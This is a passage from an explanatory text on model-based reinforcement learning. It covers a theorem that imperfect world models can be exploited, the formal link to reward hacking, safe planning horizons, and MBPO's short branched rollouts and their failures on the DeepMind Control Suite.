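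Later work kept ME-TRPO's ensembles more consistently than its other parts. Of the 20 algorithms that Wei and colleagues compare in detail, seven use ensembles. ME-TRPO only sampled from the ensemble and counted how many of its models showed the policy improving. Many newer methods also penalize disagreement between the models or end a rollout because of it. The method in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, ends a rollout when any two networks differ by more than a set amount. Without this cutoff, it performed worse than the policy it was supposed to improve.

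## A proof that imperfect models can be exploited

Ensembles and stopping rules reduce the harm from a model's errors, but they don't rule out exploitation. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University prove that, in a strict sense, high accuracy doesn't rule it out either. Unless a model orders policies exactly as the real environment does, it will almost always put some pair of them in the wrong order. The practical effect depends on which pairs these are and whether training reaches them.

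### Ranking and accuracy

The definition compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Usually one is the real environment and the other is a learned world model. The pair is exploitable if some policy A has a higher value than some policy B in one model but a lower value in the other. Both models use the same reward function, so they can differ only in their transition probabilities. The earlier example meets this definition, because the safe route was really worth 5 and the jump 3, but the jump was worth 6.7 in the planner's model.

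As with the overrated jump that was still the right choice, errors of any size are harmless if the model still ranks the policies correctly. If two policies really return 50 and 40, a model that predicts 30 and 25 ranks them correctly, while one that predicts 44 and 45 is much closer to the truth but leads the agent to pick the worse policy. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) likewise points out that an agent might act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

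*PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot policies in a standard simulator, which served as the real environment, and in two video world models. One world model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The other's were off by 8.3 points, and it underestimated the strongest policies most. Three policies with real success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% scored 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in the second model, so the best of the three came last. With 300 trials per policy, gaps this small could be due to chance. If they are not, the second model is exploitable by the definition, although the test involved no training.

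Accuracy still limits how harmful a reversal can be. If a model's estimate for every policy is within 5 units of the real value, the model can only reverse pairs whose real values are less than 10 units apart. But small one-step errors can compound into large errors in value. Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* that these compounded errors can change the ranking of algorithms tested in models of spreading processes such as epidemics.

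### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, and defines a policy as a list of action probabilities. With three states and two actions, for example, a policy consists of three numbers, which give the probability of taking the first action in each state. Every policy is therefore a point in a cube. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes every point in some ball, however small.

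Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open subset, every pair of models is exploitable on that set unless at least one model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically, including ties.

Two models that are not equivalent must, by definition, disagree about some pair of policies, but the disagreement could be mild, with one model ranking A above B and the other rating them equal. The theorem proves that they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders. A learned model is hardly ever equivalent to its environment, because it would have to reproduce the order of infinitely many policies exactly. Almost every learned model is therefore exploitable in this sense, however much data it was trained on.

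### The gradient argument

The proof compares how the two models' values change when the policy changes slightly.

1. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. It therefore changes smoothly and has a gradient, the direction of change in the probabilities that raises the value fastest.
2. Suppose that at some policy the gradient is (2, 1) in the environment and (1, 2) in the model. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the real value by about +0.01 and the model's value by about −0.01. The old and new policies form a reversed pair. The same method works whenever the gradients point in different directions.
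3. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a small step along either one raises one value and lowers the other.
4. The only remaining case is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, wherever neither is zero. Ratios of polynomials are rigid, so their behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere, and the gradients must be aligned across the whole space of policies. Now take two policies with the same real value. One can be changed gradually into the other without altering the real value on the way. The model's value stays constant along this path too, because its gradient is aligned with the real one. The model therefore has the same ties as the environment, and a further step shows that its value rises whenever the real value does. The two models are equivalent, which the theorem excluded.

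The second step also shows why a reversed pair need not harm an agent. An optimiser follows the model's gradient, (1, 2), and a small step in that direction also raises the real value, because the real gradient, (2, 1), is only 37 degrees away. The reversed pair lies in a sideways direction, which the optimiser doesn't follow. For small steps, training in the model lowers the real value only where the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, and the theorem doesn't show that training will reach such a point.

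### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

The theorem also covers sets that contain only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, so the reversed pairs aren't limited to the poor or very random policies that no competent training method would produce. Take the set of all policies whose value is within some margin of the best. A policy comfortably inside the margin stays inside it after any sufficiently small change, so the set contains a small ball around that policy. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies. If the most likely action in each state must have a probability of at least 90%, a policy that gives it 95% everywhere can change slightly in every direction and still meet the requirement.

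The possible loss from choosing the wrong near-optimal policy depends on whether "near-optimal" is measured in the real environment or in the learned model. If every policy in the set is within 1 unit of the best in reality, the wrong choice loses at most 1 unit. But an agent trained in a world model finds policies that are near-optimal in the model, and these could be far worse in reality. The theorem guarantees that either set contains a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how much worse the wrong choice is.

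### The link to reward hacking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapted their definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward function, and performs poorly on the true one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit. If the proxy only rewards cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the second plan is worth twice as much. This reversal makes the two reward functions hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the true reward in this example.

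In reward hacking the reward is wrong and the dynamics are correct, whereas in model exploitation the dynamics are wrong and the reward is correct. Any case of exploitation can still be rewritten as a case of hacking. If the model wrongly ranks the jump above the safe route, we can keep the real dynamics and define a proxy that rewards each state and action in proportion to how much more often the jumping policy visits it than the safe policy does. The jumping policy must score higher on this proxy, although it scores lower on the original reward, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. This is a mathematical translation made after we know which two policies the model misranks, and nobody would choose such a proxy in practice.

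The reverse translation, from a faulty reward to a faulty world model, can fail. Suppose an agent has two buttons and the true reward is 1 for every press of the left button, but a faulty proxy rewards presses of the right button instead. Under the proxy, "always press right" scores higher than "always press left", which reverses their true order. No error in a world model's predictions of the next state could cause this reversal, because the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

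A policy's value also depends on rewards more simply than on transition probabilities. Value is proportional to the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles it, while transition probabilities multiply over successive steps. Skalse and colleagues had already proved that hacking is unavoidable on policy sets with an open subset, but their proof relied on value being proportional to rewards. The gradient argument covers both rewards and transitions, and includes their result as a special case.

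The comparison does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward function on such a set, there is a different, non-trivial proxy that never reverses the ranking of two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this result needs a minor extra condition on how the policies differ. They also showed that transition models have no matching guarantee. In their counterexample, an agent starts in either of two states with equal probability, and in each state one of two actions earns a reward of 1. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one state. Every possible world model ranks these three policies in the same, correct order.

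The guarantee fails in the counterexample because all the models are equivalent, so there is no different but safe model to find. Exploitation is also impossible in this task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", which is true of some sets, but this example doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable in finite sets. If the policies in a finite set all have different real values, a model will rank them correctly once its error in value is less than half the smallest gap between those values. That gap may be tiny, though, when there are as many policies as in Sutton's maze. Simple conditions for safety on finite sets remain an open question.

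Even for rewards, Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and warn that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a looser definition. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the states and actions that some base policy visits, and count hacking only if optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. A similar test for world models could use the data-collecting policy as the base. The Doom controller trained at a temperature of 1.00 would comfortably avoid being counted as hacking, since it survived about four times as long as random play, even though the model had overestimated the controller's performance.

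### A safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one rates A above B by more than ε and the other rates B above A by more than ε. They calculate how far ahead an agent can plan without risking such a reversal.

The calculation measures the model's error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to three states with real probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while a model gives 0.17, 0.17 and 0.66. The differences add up to 0.28, so the distance is 0.14. Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no outcome in common. The theorem uses δ, the largest distance for any state and action.

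Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how this error grows with time. The real and predicted distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ after one step, and each further step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. With δ = 0.01, at least 37% of it remains after 100 steps. The older version of the lemma in effect added a fresh error of δ at every step, which would eventually account for more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr's correction gives the smallest possible general limit on the error in a policy's value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h is the effective horizon, that limit is

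B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If B is no greater than ε, the two models can't be ε-exploitable. Solving for the longest horizon that meets this condition gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 has a safe horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) needs δ of about 0.0001, because planning ten times as far ahead takes a model about a hundred times as accurate.

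| Largest one-step error, δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 105.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 321.8 |

A tolerance of 1 is strict for a long horizon, since the largest possible return at h = 100 is 100. If we accept reversals of up to 10 units, the horizon can be about 100 with δ near 0.001.

A very simple environment reaches the limit. The agent earns 1 unit per step in a good state and nothing in a bad state, which it can never leave. One action keeps it in the good state, and the other drops it into the bad state with probability 0.01. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the right action earns 11 units, while following the model earns 10. With a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50. An error of one percentage point in the model can thus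 reduce the return by about half.

If the model rates the worse policy only slightly higher, the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable, however large the real loss. The harm from this gap in the definition is limited within the safe horizon, because the model's value for every policy is then within ε of the truth. It follows, by an argument Lobel and Parr set out, that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the best real policy by at most 2ε.

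The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee and can be very pessimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the formula's limit with the largest actual reversal for a family of policies in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. One model, with an error of δ = 0.64, had a limit of 8.52 but an actual reversal of 4.35. Another had a larger error, 0.81, but a reversal of only 0.66. A third, with δ = 0.14, caused no reversal, although its limit was 5.58.

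Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for physical systems because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a robot will certainly stop at 2.00 metres and its model gives probability 1 to 2.01 metres, the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a stop in another room. Because δ is a maximum, one badly predicted action can shrink the safe horizon for the whole model, even if no sensible policy would take that action. δ would be hard to measure for a large neural network, let alone reduce to 0.0001.

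An agent could instead plan with a shorter horizon than the task has. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had already shown in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can help. In random environments with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99, they fitted models to small samples and planned with various values of γ. Real performance was best at an intermediate γ, which rose as the models received more data. Their explanation resembles the optimizer's curse. With γ = 0 and a known reward function, usually only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. With a long horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies could be optimal, so the planner has more chances to choose one because of an error.

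But a shorter horizon changes the agent's objective. If the task's horizon is 100 and the agent plans with 11, the safe-horizon guarantee only covers rewards as the agent discounts them. By Jiang and colleagues' bound, ignoring the later rewards could cost up to 89 of a possible 100 units, even with a perfect model. (Limiting the length of synthetic rollouts is a different measure, since a critic can still account for rewards beyond the end of the rollout.)

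### Reversals among trained policies

Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet cover continuous states or environments the agent can only partly observe, which excludes most robots. They also call their basic definition restrictive and doubt that small, rare reversals raise serious safety concerns. They trained no agents, so experiments are needed to find out how often reversals happen in practice and how serious they are.

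Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, provide some early evidence that an exploitable model can still be useful for choosing between policies. They collected 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a cheetah and a walker, and ranked them by their returns in a learned model. The rank correlations with real returns were 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, which implies that the models reversed about 2% and 10% of pairs. These reversals made both models exploitable, but they ranked most pairs correctly. One reason is that errors common to two policies cancel when the agent compares them. For walker policies from the same training run, the error in the difference between two values was about a tenth of the two separate errors combined.

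For the walker, choosing from a larger pool of candidates still increased the harm from the model's errors. The average loss from picking the candidate the model rated highest rose from 4.7% with 8 candidates to 8.3% with 32, on a normalised scale. For the cheetah, the loss was close to zero and fell as the pool grew.

Ariq and Ahmad also trained ten policies for each body for 500 more updates in the fixed model. For three cheetah policies and two walker policies, the model ranked the versions before and after this training in the wrong order. Average real returns fell for both bodies, but so did average predicted returns, so the training mostly failed to raise even the predicted returns. This is weak evidence of exploitation in the usual sense, where predicted return rises as real return falls. In one cheetah case, the real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose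 from 371.6 to 372.9. This pair is exploitable under the original definition but would not be with a tolerance of 2 units, even though the real return fell by almost 180.

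## Short simulated rollouts: MBPO

An agent can limit the damage from its world model's errors by relying on the model for only a few steps at a time. Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO) in 2019. It generates a great many synthetic rollouts, each starting from a real state and lasting 1 to 25 steps. MBPO learned several simulated movement tasks with about a tenth of the real data that the best model-free methods needed. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches it. Janner and colleagues also concluded that MBPO avoids model exploitation, though they had much less evidence for this than for its data efficiency.

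### Branching from real states

ME-TRPO and similar methods began each imagined rollout at the start of an episode. To practise the 800th step of a task, an agent needed about 800 predictions in a row, each built on the one before. Longer tasks therefore required longer rollouts. Janner and colleagues note that researchers who used this approach tested it on shortened versions of the standard tasks.

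MBPO uses branched rollouts instead. The program picks a real state from the replay buffer, perhaps from the 800th step of an old episode, and runs the current policy in the model from there for k steps. With k = 1, the agent can practise that part of the task with a single prediction, so MBPO could train on the full 1,000-step versions of the tasks.

The disadvantage is that older policies chose the starting states. If a robot has just learned to run but its buffer mostly contains stumbling, most branches will start in a stumble. A longer branch gives the current policy more time to reach the states it would really visit, but it adds more model error. Janner describes this as a trade-off between off-policy error, which comes from reusing an old policy's experience, and model bias.

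The full procedure works as follows.

1. At the start of each epoch of 1,000 real steps, the training procedure refits an ensemble of seven networks to the real transitions. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward, and trains on its own random sample of the data.
2. The agent takes one real step with its current policy and stores the transition.
3. The program draws 400 states from the buffer and runs a k-step rollout from each. At every step, it picks one of the networks at random, as ME-TRPO does. It stores the results in a second buffer.
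4. The agent updates its critic and policy 20 to 40 times with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that learns from stored transitions and encourages the policy to keep its actions somewhat random.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the epoch ends.

The model generates 400 synthetic transitions for every real one at k = 1, and 6,000 at k = 15. This extra data allows many updates per real step. SAC on its own normally makes one, and could overfit a small buffer if it made many more.

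Users of the code that Janner and colleagues released for *Model-Based Policy Optimization* must write a rule for when an episode ends in each new environment, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. The Doom agent's model, by contrast, had to predict when the agent would die, which gave the controller one more prediction to exploit.

### How errors grow along a rollout

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple limit on compounding error in a deterministic environment. Suppose the model's one-step error is never more than ε, and the real environment multiplies the difference between two states by at most L at each step. If the actions are fixed in advance, the prediction after k steps is off by at most

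ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If L is 0.9, differences shrink over time and the error never exceeds 10ε. If L is 1, the limit on the error grows steadily, reaching kε after k steps. If L is 1.1, differences grow by 10% per step, as in the earlier millimetre example, and the limit reaches 32ε after 15 steps and more than a billion ε after 200.

The formula assumes that the one-step error stays below ε in every state the rollout visits. Long rollouts often break this assumption, because an early mistake leads to states unlike any in the training data. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from a simple game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets with moving bullseyes. The model predicts each image from the previous one. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model sometimes misplaces it, but it can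 predict everything else perfectly.

In a rollout, the misplaced bullseyes produce an image that the real game would never show. The model has no training data for such an image, so it makes more mistakes in the next one. Eventually the model predicts that a target has little chance of surviving more than a few steps. This makes the model almost useless for planning, even though no model of this type could have had a lower one-step error.

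Talvitie's remedy is to feed the model its own flawed predictions during training and teach it to predict the correct next state anyway. This works in deterministic environments but can teach the model wrong predictions in random ones. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and then left alone. If the real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails, the model should keep predicting tails, but the training procedure would count this as an error. MBPO avoids the problem more simply by ending the rollout before the errors have grown much.

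### A bound that recommends no model

Janner and colleagues calculated how far a policy's real return could fall below its return in the model. For full-length rollouts, the shortfall is at most

2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ).

Here r is the largest possible reward, and ε_m is the model's error in total variation distance, averaged over the data-collecting policy's states at the time step where that average is largest. The policy change, ε_π, is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. If a policy's predicted return improves by more than this penalty, its real return must improve too.

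The guarantee is too loose to use. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198, while the largest possible return is 100. Each 0.01 of policy change adds 400 to the penalty.

The limit is loose partly because it allows rewards as low as −1. The older simulation lemma, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, gives a limit of 99 for the same error. If the error is at most 0.01 in every state, Lobel and Parr's tight limit is about 50, still half of the largest possible return.

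For branched rollouts of k steps, the penalty becomes

2r[γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)].

With the same model error and no policy change, this is only 2 for one-step rollouts and 30 for 15-step rollouts. But a learning agent has to change its policy, and then the formula always gives k = 0 as the best rollout length, which means not using the model at all.

This is because adding one step to a rollout raises the last term inside the brackets by more than it lowers the first two. The first two terms together fall by γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ), which is never more than ε_π/(1 − γ). The last term rises by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is at least twice that decrease, even if the model is perfect on the old policy's data.

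The recommendation depends on the 2ε_π in the last term, which comes from a worst-case assumption about how badly the model predicts the new policy's behaviour. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on data from one policy. They then continued to optimise the policy and measured the models' errors on the later policies without refitting the models. The models generalised to new behaviour better than the bound assumed. Their errors grew as the policy moved away from the original one, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

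They then replaced the worst-case figure with ε_m′, the model's error on the current policy's states:

2r[γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γ^kε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′/(1 − γ)].

An extra step now reduces the penalty whenever γ^k × ε_π is greater than ε_m′. For example, if the policy has changed by 0.1 and the model's error on the new policy is 0.05, the best rollout length is 69 steps. Under the worst-case assumption, the model's error would have counted as at least 0.2, and the best length would have been zero.

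The revised formula gives a reason to use a model, but still no useful guarantee. In this example, the penalty is about 1,690 at 69 steps and 2,000 at zero, while the largest possible return is only 100. The formula also fits the experiments poorly. The simulated robots are deterministic, so each action has one exact outcome, but MBPO's networks predict bell curves. The total variation distance between an exact outcome and a bell curve is 1, however narrow the curve is.

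Other analyses favour short branches over full rollouts. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2020) derived a tighter guarantee for short branches in agents that learn several tasks. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied branches of random length and found that the model-error term depends on the effective horizon multiplied by the average branch length, not the horizon squared. With a horizon of 100 and an average branch of ten steps, the factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

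However, the second paper shows that very short branches can make an agent shortsighted if it counts only the rewards within them. MBPO's critic avoids this by estimating the rewards after the branch ends.

### The experiments

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO reached the same return after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Across the tasks, its final returns were close to those of the best model-free methods. It also learned faster than the earlier model-based methods in the comparison.

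The high update ratio doesn't explain this result. When Janner and colleagues trained SAC on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a similar number of updates but no synthetic data, it learned only slightly faster than usual. Lai, Shen and colleagues later found in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, on Ant and a two-legged walker, SAC did worse with 20 updates per step than with one. The synthetic data evidently helped the agent use the extra updates without overfitting.

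Janner and colleagues also compared rollout lengths on Hopper.

| Rollout length, k | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | Kept much of MBPO's benefit |
| Growing from 1 to 15 | Best performance |
| 200 | Worse than shorter rollouts |
| 500 | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

In the best version, k stayed at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps and then grew steadily until step 100,000. Longer rollouts make sense later in training because the model has little data at first and improves as the buffer fills. Janner and colleagues kept k at 1 throughout for three other tasks, including the half cheetah, and raised it gradually to 25 for Ant and Humanoid.

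The result at 200 steps is surprising because they judged the model accurate enough for rollouts of that length. That accuracy evidently wasn't enough to make long rollouts useful for training, and the experiment doesn't show why. It also covered only one robot, and the best length varies between simulators. Lai and colleagues found in preliminary tests that even two-step rollouts lowered performance on three robots in PyBullet, another physics simulator.

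Longer rollouts can work with a different model or a filter for bad predictions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes M2AC, which ranks the synthetic transitions at each step by how much the networks disagree and discards the most uncertain ones. M2AC benefited from longer rollouts, while MBPO's performance dropped rapidly. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes Infoprop, a method for generating long rollouts that stay consistent with the real environment.

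How quickly errors grow during a rollout also depends on the network's design. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replayed recorded action sequences in learned models and measured the growing errors. With ordinary networks, the errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, consistently prevented this. The best value of k therefore depends partly on the kind of model MBPO uses, and better models could make longer rollouts practical.

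### Did MBPO prevent exploitation?

Janner and colleagues write that ensembles and short rollouts together are "sufficient to prevent model exploitation". To check this, they compared a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment and found that the two were highly correlated. In the other environments, the model tended to predict lower returns than the policy obtained.

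This is good evidence against the kind of failure seen in Doom, where an agent scored far better in its model than in the game. The researchers' explanation is also plausible. A short rollout from a real state gives the policy few chances to reach unfamiliar states where the model is badly wrong.

But underestimation doesn't rule out exploitation, because a model can underestimate the returns of two policies and still rank them in the wrong order. The Hopper plot shows a single trained policy, so it can't reveal whether this happened. Detecting it requires comparing policies from different stages of training, as Kurutach and colleagues did when they found that predicted return rose while real return fell.

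Janner and colleagues varied the rollout length but always used an ensemble, so their experiments don't show whether a single network would have been enough. They also didn't report whether the 500-step rollouts failed because the policy exploited the model or because the data was simply too inaccurate to learn from.

A more basic limitation of short rollouts is that a model's error can still affect distant states, because bootstrapping lets a critic combine many rollouts. If the model wrongly predicts a large reward for some action, one-step rollouts can spread the value of that false reward back through the states in the buffer, just as the goal's value spread through Sutton's maze. The agent could learn to head for the false reward from hundreds of steps away without training on a rollout longer than one step.

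Real trials would normally correct such an overestimate, but underestimates tend to persist, as with the undervalued jump. The low predicted returns that Janner and colleagues found reassuring could therefore be a sign of underestimates of this kind. Later researchers found that MBPO failed on many tasks outside its original benchmark.

The evidence supports the claim that MBPO's policies also succeeded outside the learned model, and that any remaining exploitation was mild enough for them to match the best model-free methods on the tasks tested. This claim is narrower than the one in the paper.

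### Rollout length and synthetic share

MBPO uses short rollouts but trains its policy mostly on synthetic data, so it is only partly true that it makes limited use of its model, as is sometimes said. The published algorithm updates the policy on model data alone, while Lai and colleagues report that MBPO kept 5% real data in its batches, a synthetic share of 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical range of about 5 to 20 synthetic transitions per real one, a share of 0.83 to 0.95, once the model is reliable enough.

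The synthetic share S determines how many training transitions contain a predicted outcome, and the rollout length k determines how many of those also start from a predicted state, where earlier errors may have built up. If all rollouts have length k and none ends early, a fraction S(k − 1)/k of all training transitions start from a predicted state.

| Method | Synthetic share, S | Rollout length, k | Training transitions that start from a predicted state |
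|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's maze agent | 0.99 | 1 | 0% |
| MBPO with one-step rollouts | 0.95 | 1 | 0% |
| MBPO with 15-step rollouts | 0.95 | 15 | 89% |
| ME-TRPO | 1 | 100 or 200 | 99% or more |

Shortening the rollouts from 15 steps to one removes the compounded errors, but 95% of the critic's targets still depend on the model's predictions. If the model is consistently wrong even one step ahead, lowering S will help more than shortening the rollouts. But an agent with S = 0.5 and 200-step rollouts would still take about half of its training data from states where errors may have compounded.

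Lai and colleagues studied how to choose S. In their analysis, an agent with little real data benefits from synthetic data because it would otherwise have too few examples to learn accurate values. As real data accumulates, this benefit shrinks but the model's errors still do harm, so the synthetic share should fall during training.

They then trained a second reinforcement-learning agent to adjust MBPO's settings while it learned. On all six tasks, the second agent gradually increased the share of real data, and MBPO performed better than with its original settings. Adjusting only this share produced much of the improvement on almost every task. Hiraoka and colleagues also found that changing the mix of real and synthetic data during training substantially improved long-term learning. A fixed synthetic share of 0.95 was therefore probably too high late in training, even on tasks where MBPO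 worked well.

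## Raising the share of synthetic data: MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. By late 2024, about five years later, their paper had about 1,000 citations, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil knew of only two studies that had run MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), another common collection that uses the same physics simulator. In their own DMC tests, the synthetic data stopped the agent from learning anything on several tasks.

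Long training times probably delayed this discovery. The researchers estimated that six DMC tasks, with six training runs of 500,000 steps each, would have taken about 104 days on a GPU with the original program. They rewrote the program to finish in about four days.

### One method on two benchmarks

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used the same MBPO settings, including one-step rollouts and 95% synthetic training data, on both Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. On Gym, MBPO learned faster than SAC on all six tasks and was as data-efficient as the original version, which used longer rollouts.

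Across fifteen of the more challenging DMC tasks, MBPO matched SAC on some and learned more slowly on others. On six, it never did better than the random policy it started with, although SAC started improving almost immediately. MBPO without its synthetic data is SAC, so adding that data must have caused the failure.

A follow-up by the same two researchers, first released in October 2025 and later revised, reports seven failures instead of six. They are standing and hopping with a one-legged hopper, walking and running with a four-legged robot, and standing, walking and running with a humanoid. The extra task is probably humanoid-run, since the first paper's discussion of its six failures fits the other six tasks.

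The first paper's conclusion also overstates its results. It describes synthetic data as harmful on all fifteen DMC tasks, but the paper reports elsewhere that MBPO learned some of them as efficiently as SAC and did relatively well on the two-legged walker. It would be more accurate to say that synthetic data rarely helped on DMC and prevented all learning on six tasks.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found the same problem in Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which predicts the future in a compressed representation and uses its imagined rollouts to train only the policy. ALM is built on DDPG, a model-free method whose policy picks a single action in each state and adds random noise to explore. On the same six tasks, ALM failed to improve, while a version that trained its policy only on real transitions did well. ALM and MBPO have little in common apart from the Dyna loop, so a bug in one program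 is unlikely to explain the failure.

Several differences between the benchmarks could matter. Only DMC uses normalised rewards. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls, whereas DMC lets the episode continue. The robots also differ in stiffness and damping, and Gym simulates them with smaller time steps. In an earlier experiment that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite, removing the early-termination rule from Gym's hopper task made MBPO fail, although ALM still succeeded. But MBPO coped with DMC's walker, which also lacks this rule, so the rule's absence can't be the whole explanation.

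### Varying the synthetic share

To measure the effect of synthetic data, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied S between 0, which gives SAC, and 0.95, which gives MBPO. They used two tasks on which MBPO had failed.

| Task | Training runs per setting | Real steps per run | Effect of raising S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-stand | 6 | 100,000 | Final return fell |
| Humanoid-stand | 3 | 400,000 | Even a small share stopped any visible progress |

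Raising S adds synthetic transitions to each batch and removes the same number of real ones. With batches of 256 and 20 updates per step, an agent at S = 0 trains on 5,120 real transitions for each step it takes, while an agent at S = 0.95 trains on about 256. So the lower returns could in principle come from having too little real data in each batch.

This is unlikely to be the main reason. SAC with its usual single update per step also trains on 256 real transitions per step, and it works reliably. The humanoid result is even harder to explain this way, because a small synthetic share replaces very little of the real data. The synthetic transitions must have caused most of the damage.

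Earlier researchers had found that the best share depends on the model and the stage of training. In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016), Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues added imagined rollouts to a model-free agent on simulated robot-arm tasks. For each batch of real transitions, the agent trained on one batch of imagined transitions for every step in a rollout, so rollouts of five to ten steps gave an overall synthetic share of 0.83 to 0.91, close to MBPO's.

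"Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration" tested imagined data from several kinds of model. On a reaching task, the data always helped when the model was the true dynamics, but the benefit disappeared when the model was a neural network. Much simpler linear models, which were refitted every five episodes and only had to be accurate near the latest real data, made learning two to five times as data-efficient. However, they only work when episodes start from similar states.

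Gu and colleagues also stopped using imagined data 20,000 steps into training on a gripping task. Performance dipped briefly and then kept improving. They reasoned that a model helps most while the policy is still poor, and that the model's errors later limit how good the policy can become. Stopping also kept the critic's values from diverging, which had often happened on this task once the agent was performing well.

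The agent in Kalweit and Boedecker's *Uncertainty-driven Imagination for Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this change gradually. It relies on synthetic data while its value estimates are very uncertain and shifts toward real data as they become more certain. On three simulated robot tasks, it learned at least 40% faster than DDPG with multiple updates per step.

Both methods raise the share of real data as learning progresses, which Lai and colleagues later found works best for MBPO. However, MBPO's failures on DMC began at the start of training, so lowering S later would have come too late. The sweep also doesn't prove that every synthetic share above zero is harmful, since *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) used just 5% synthetic data to stabilise a different agent.

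### Errors in the model and the critic

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the true target, which combined the next observation and the reward. A model that always predicted zero would score 100%. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, it settled above 25% on the humanoid and four-legged tasks and above 100% on the hopper tasks.

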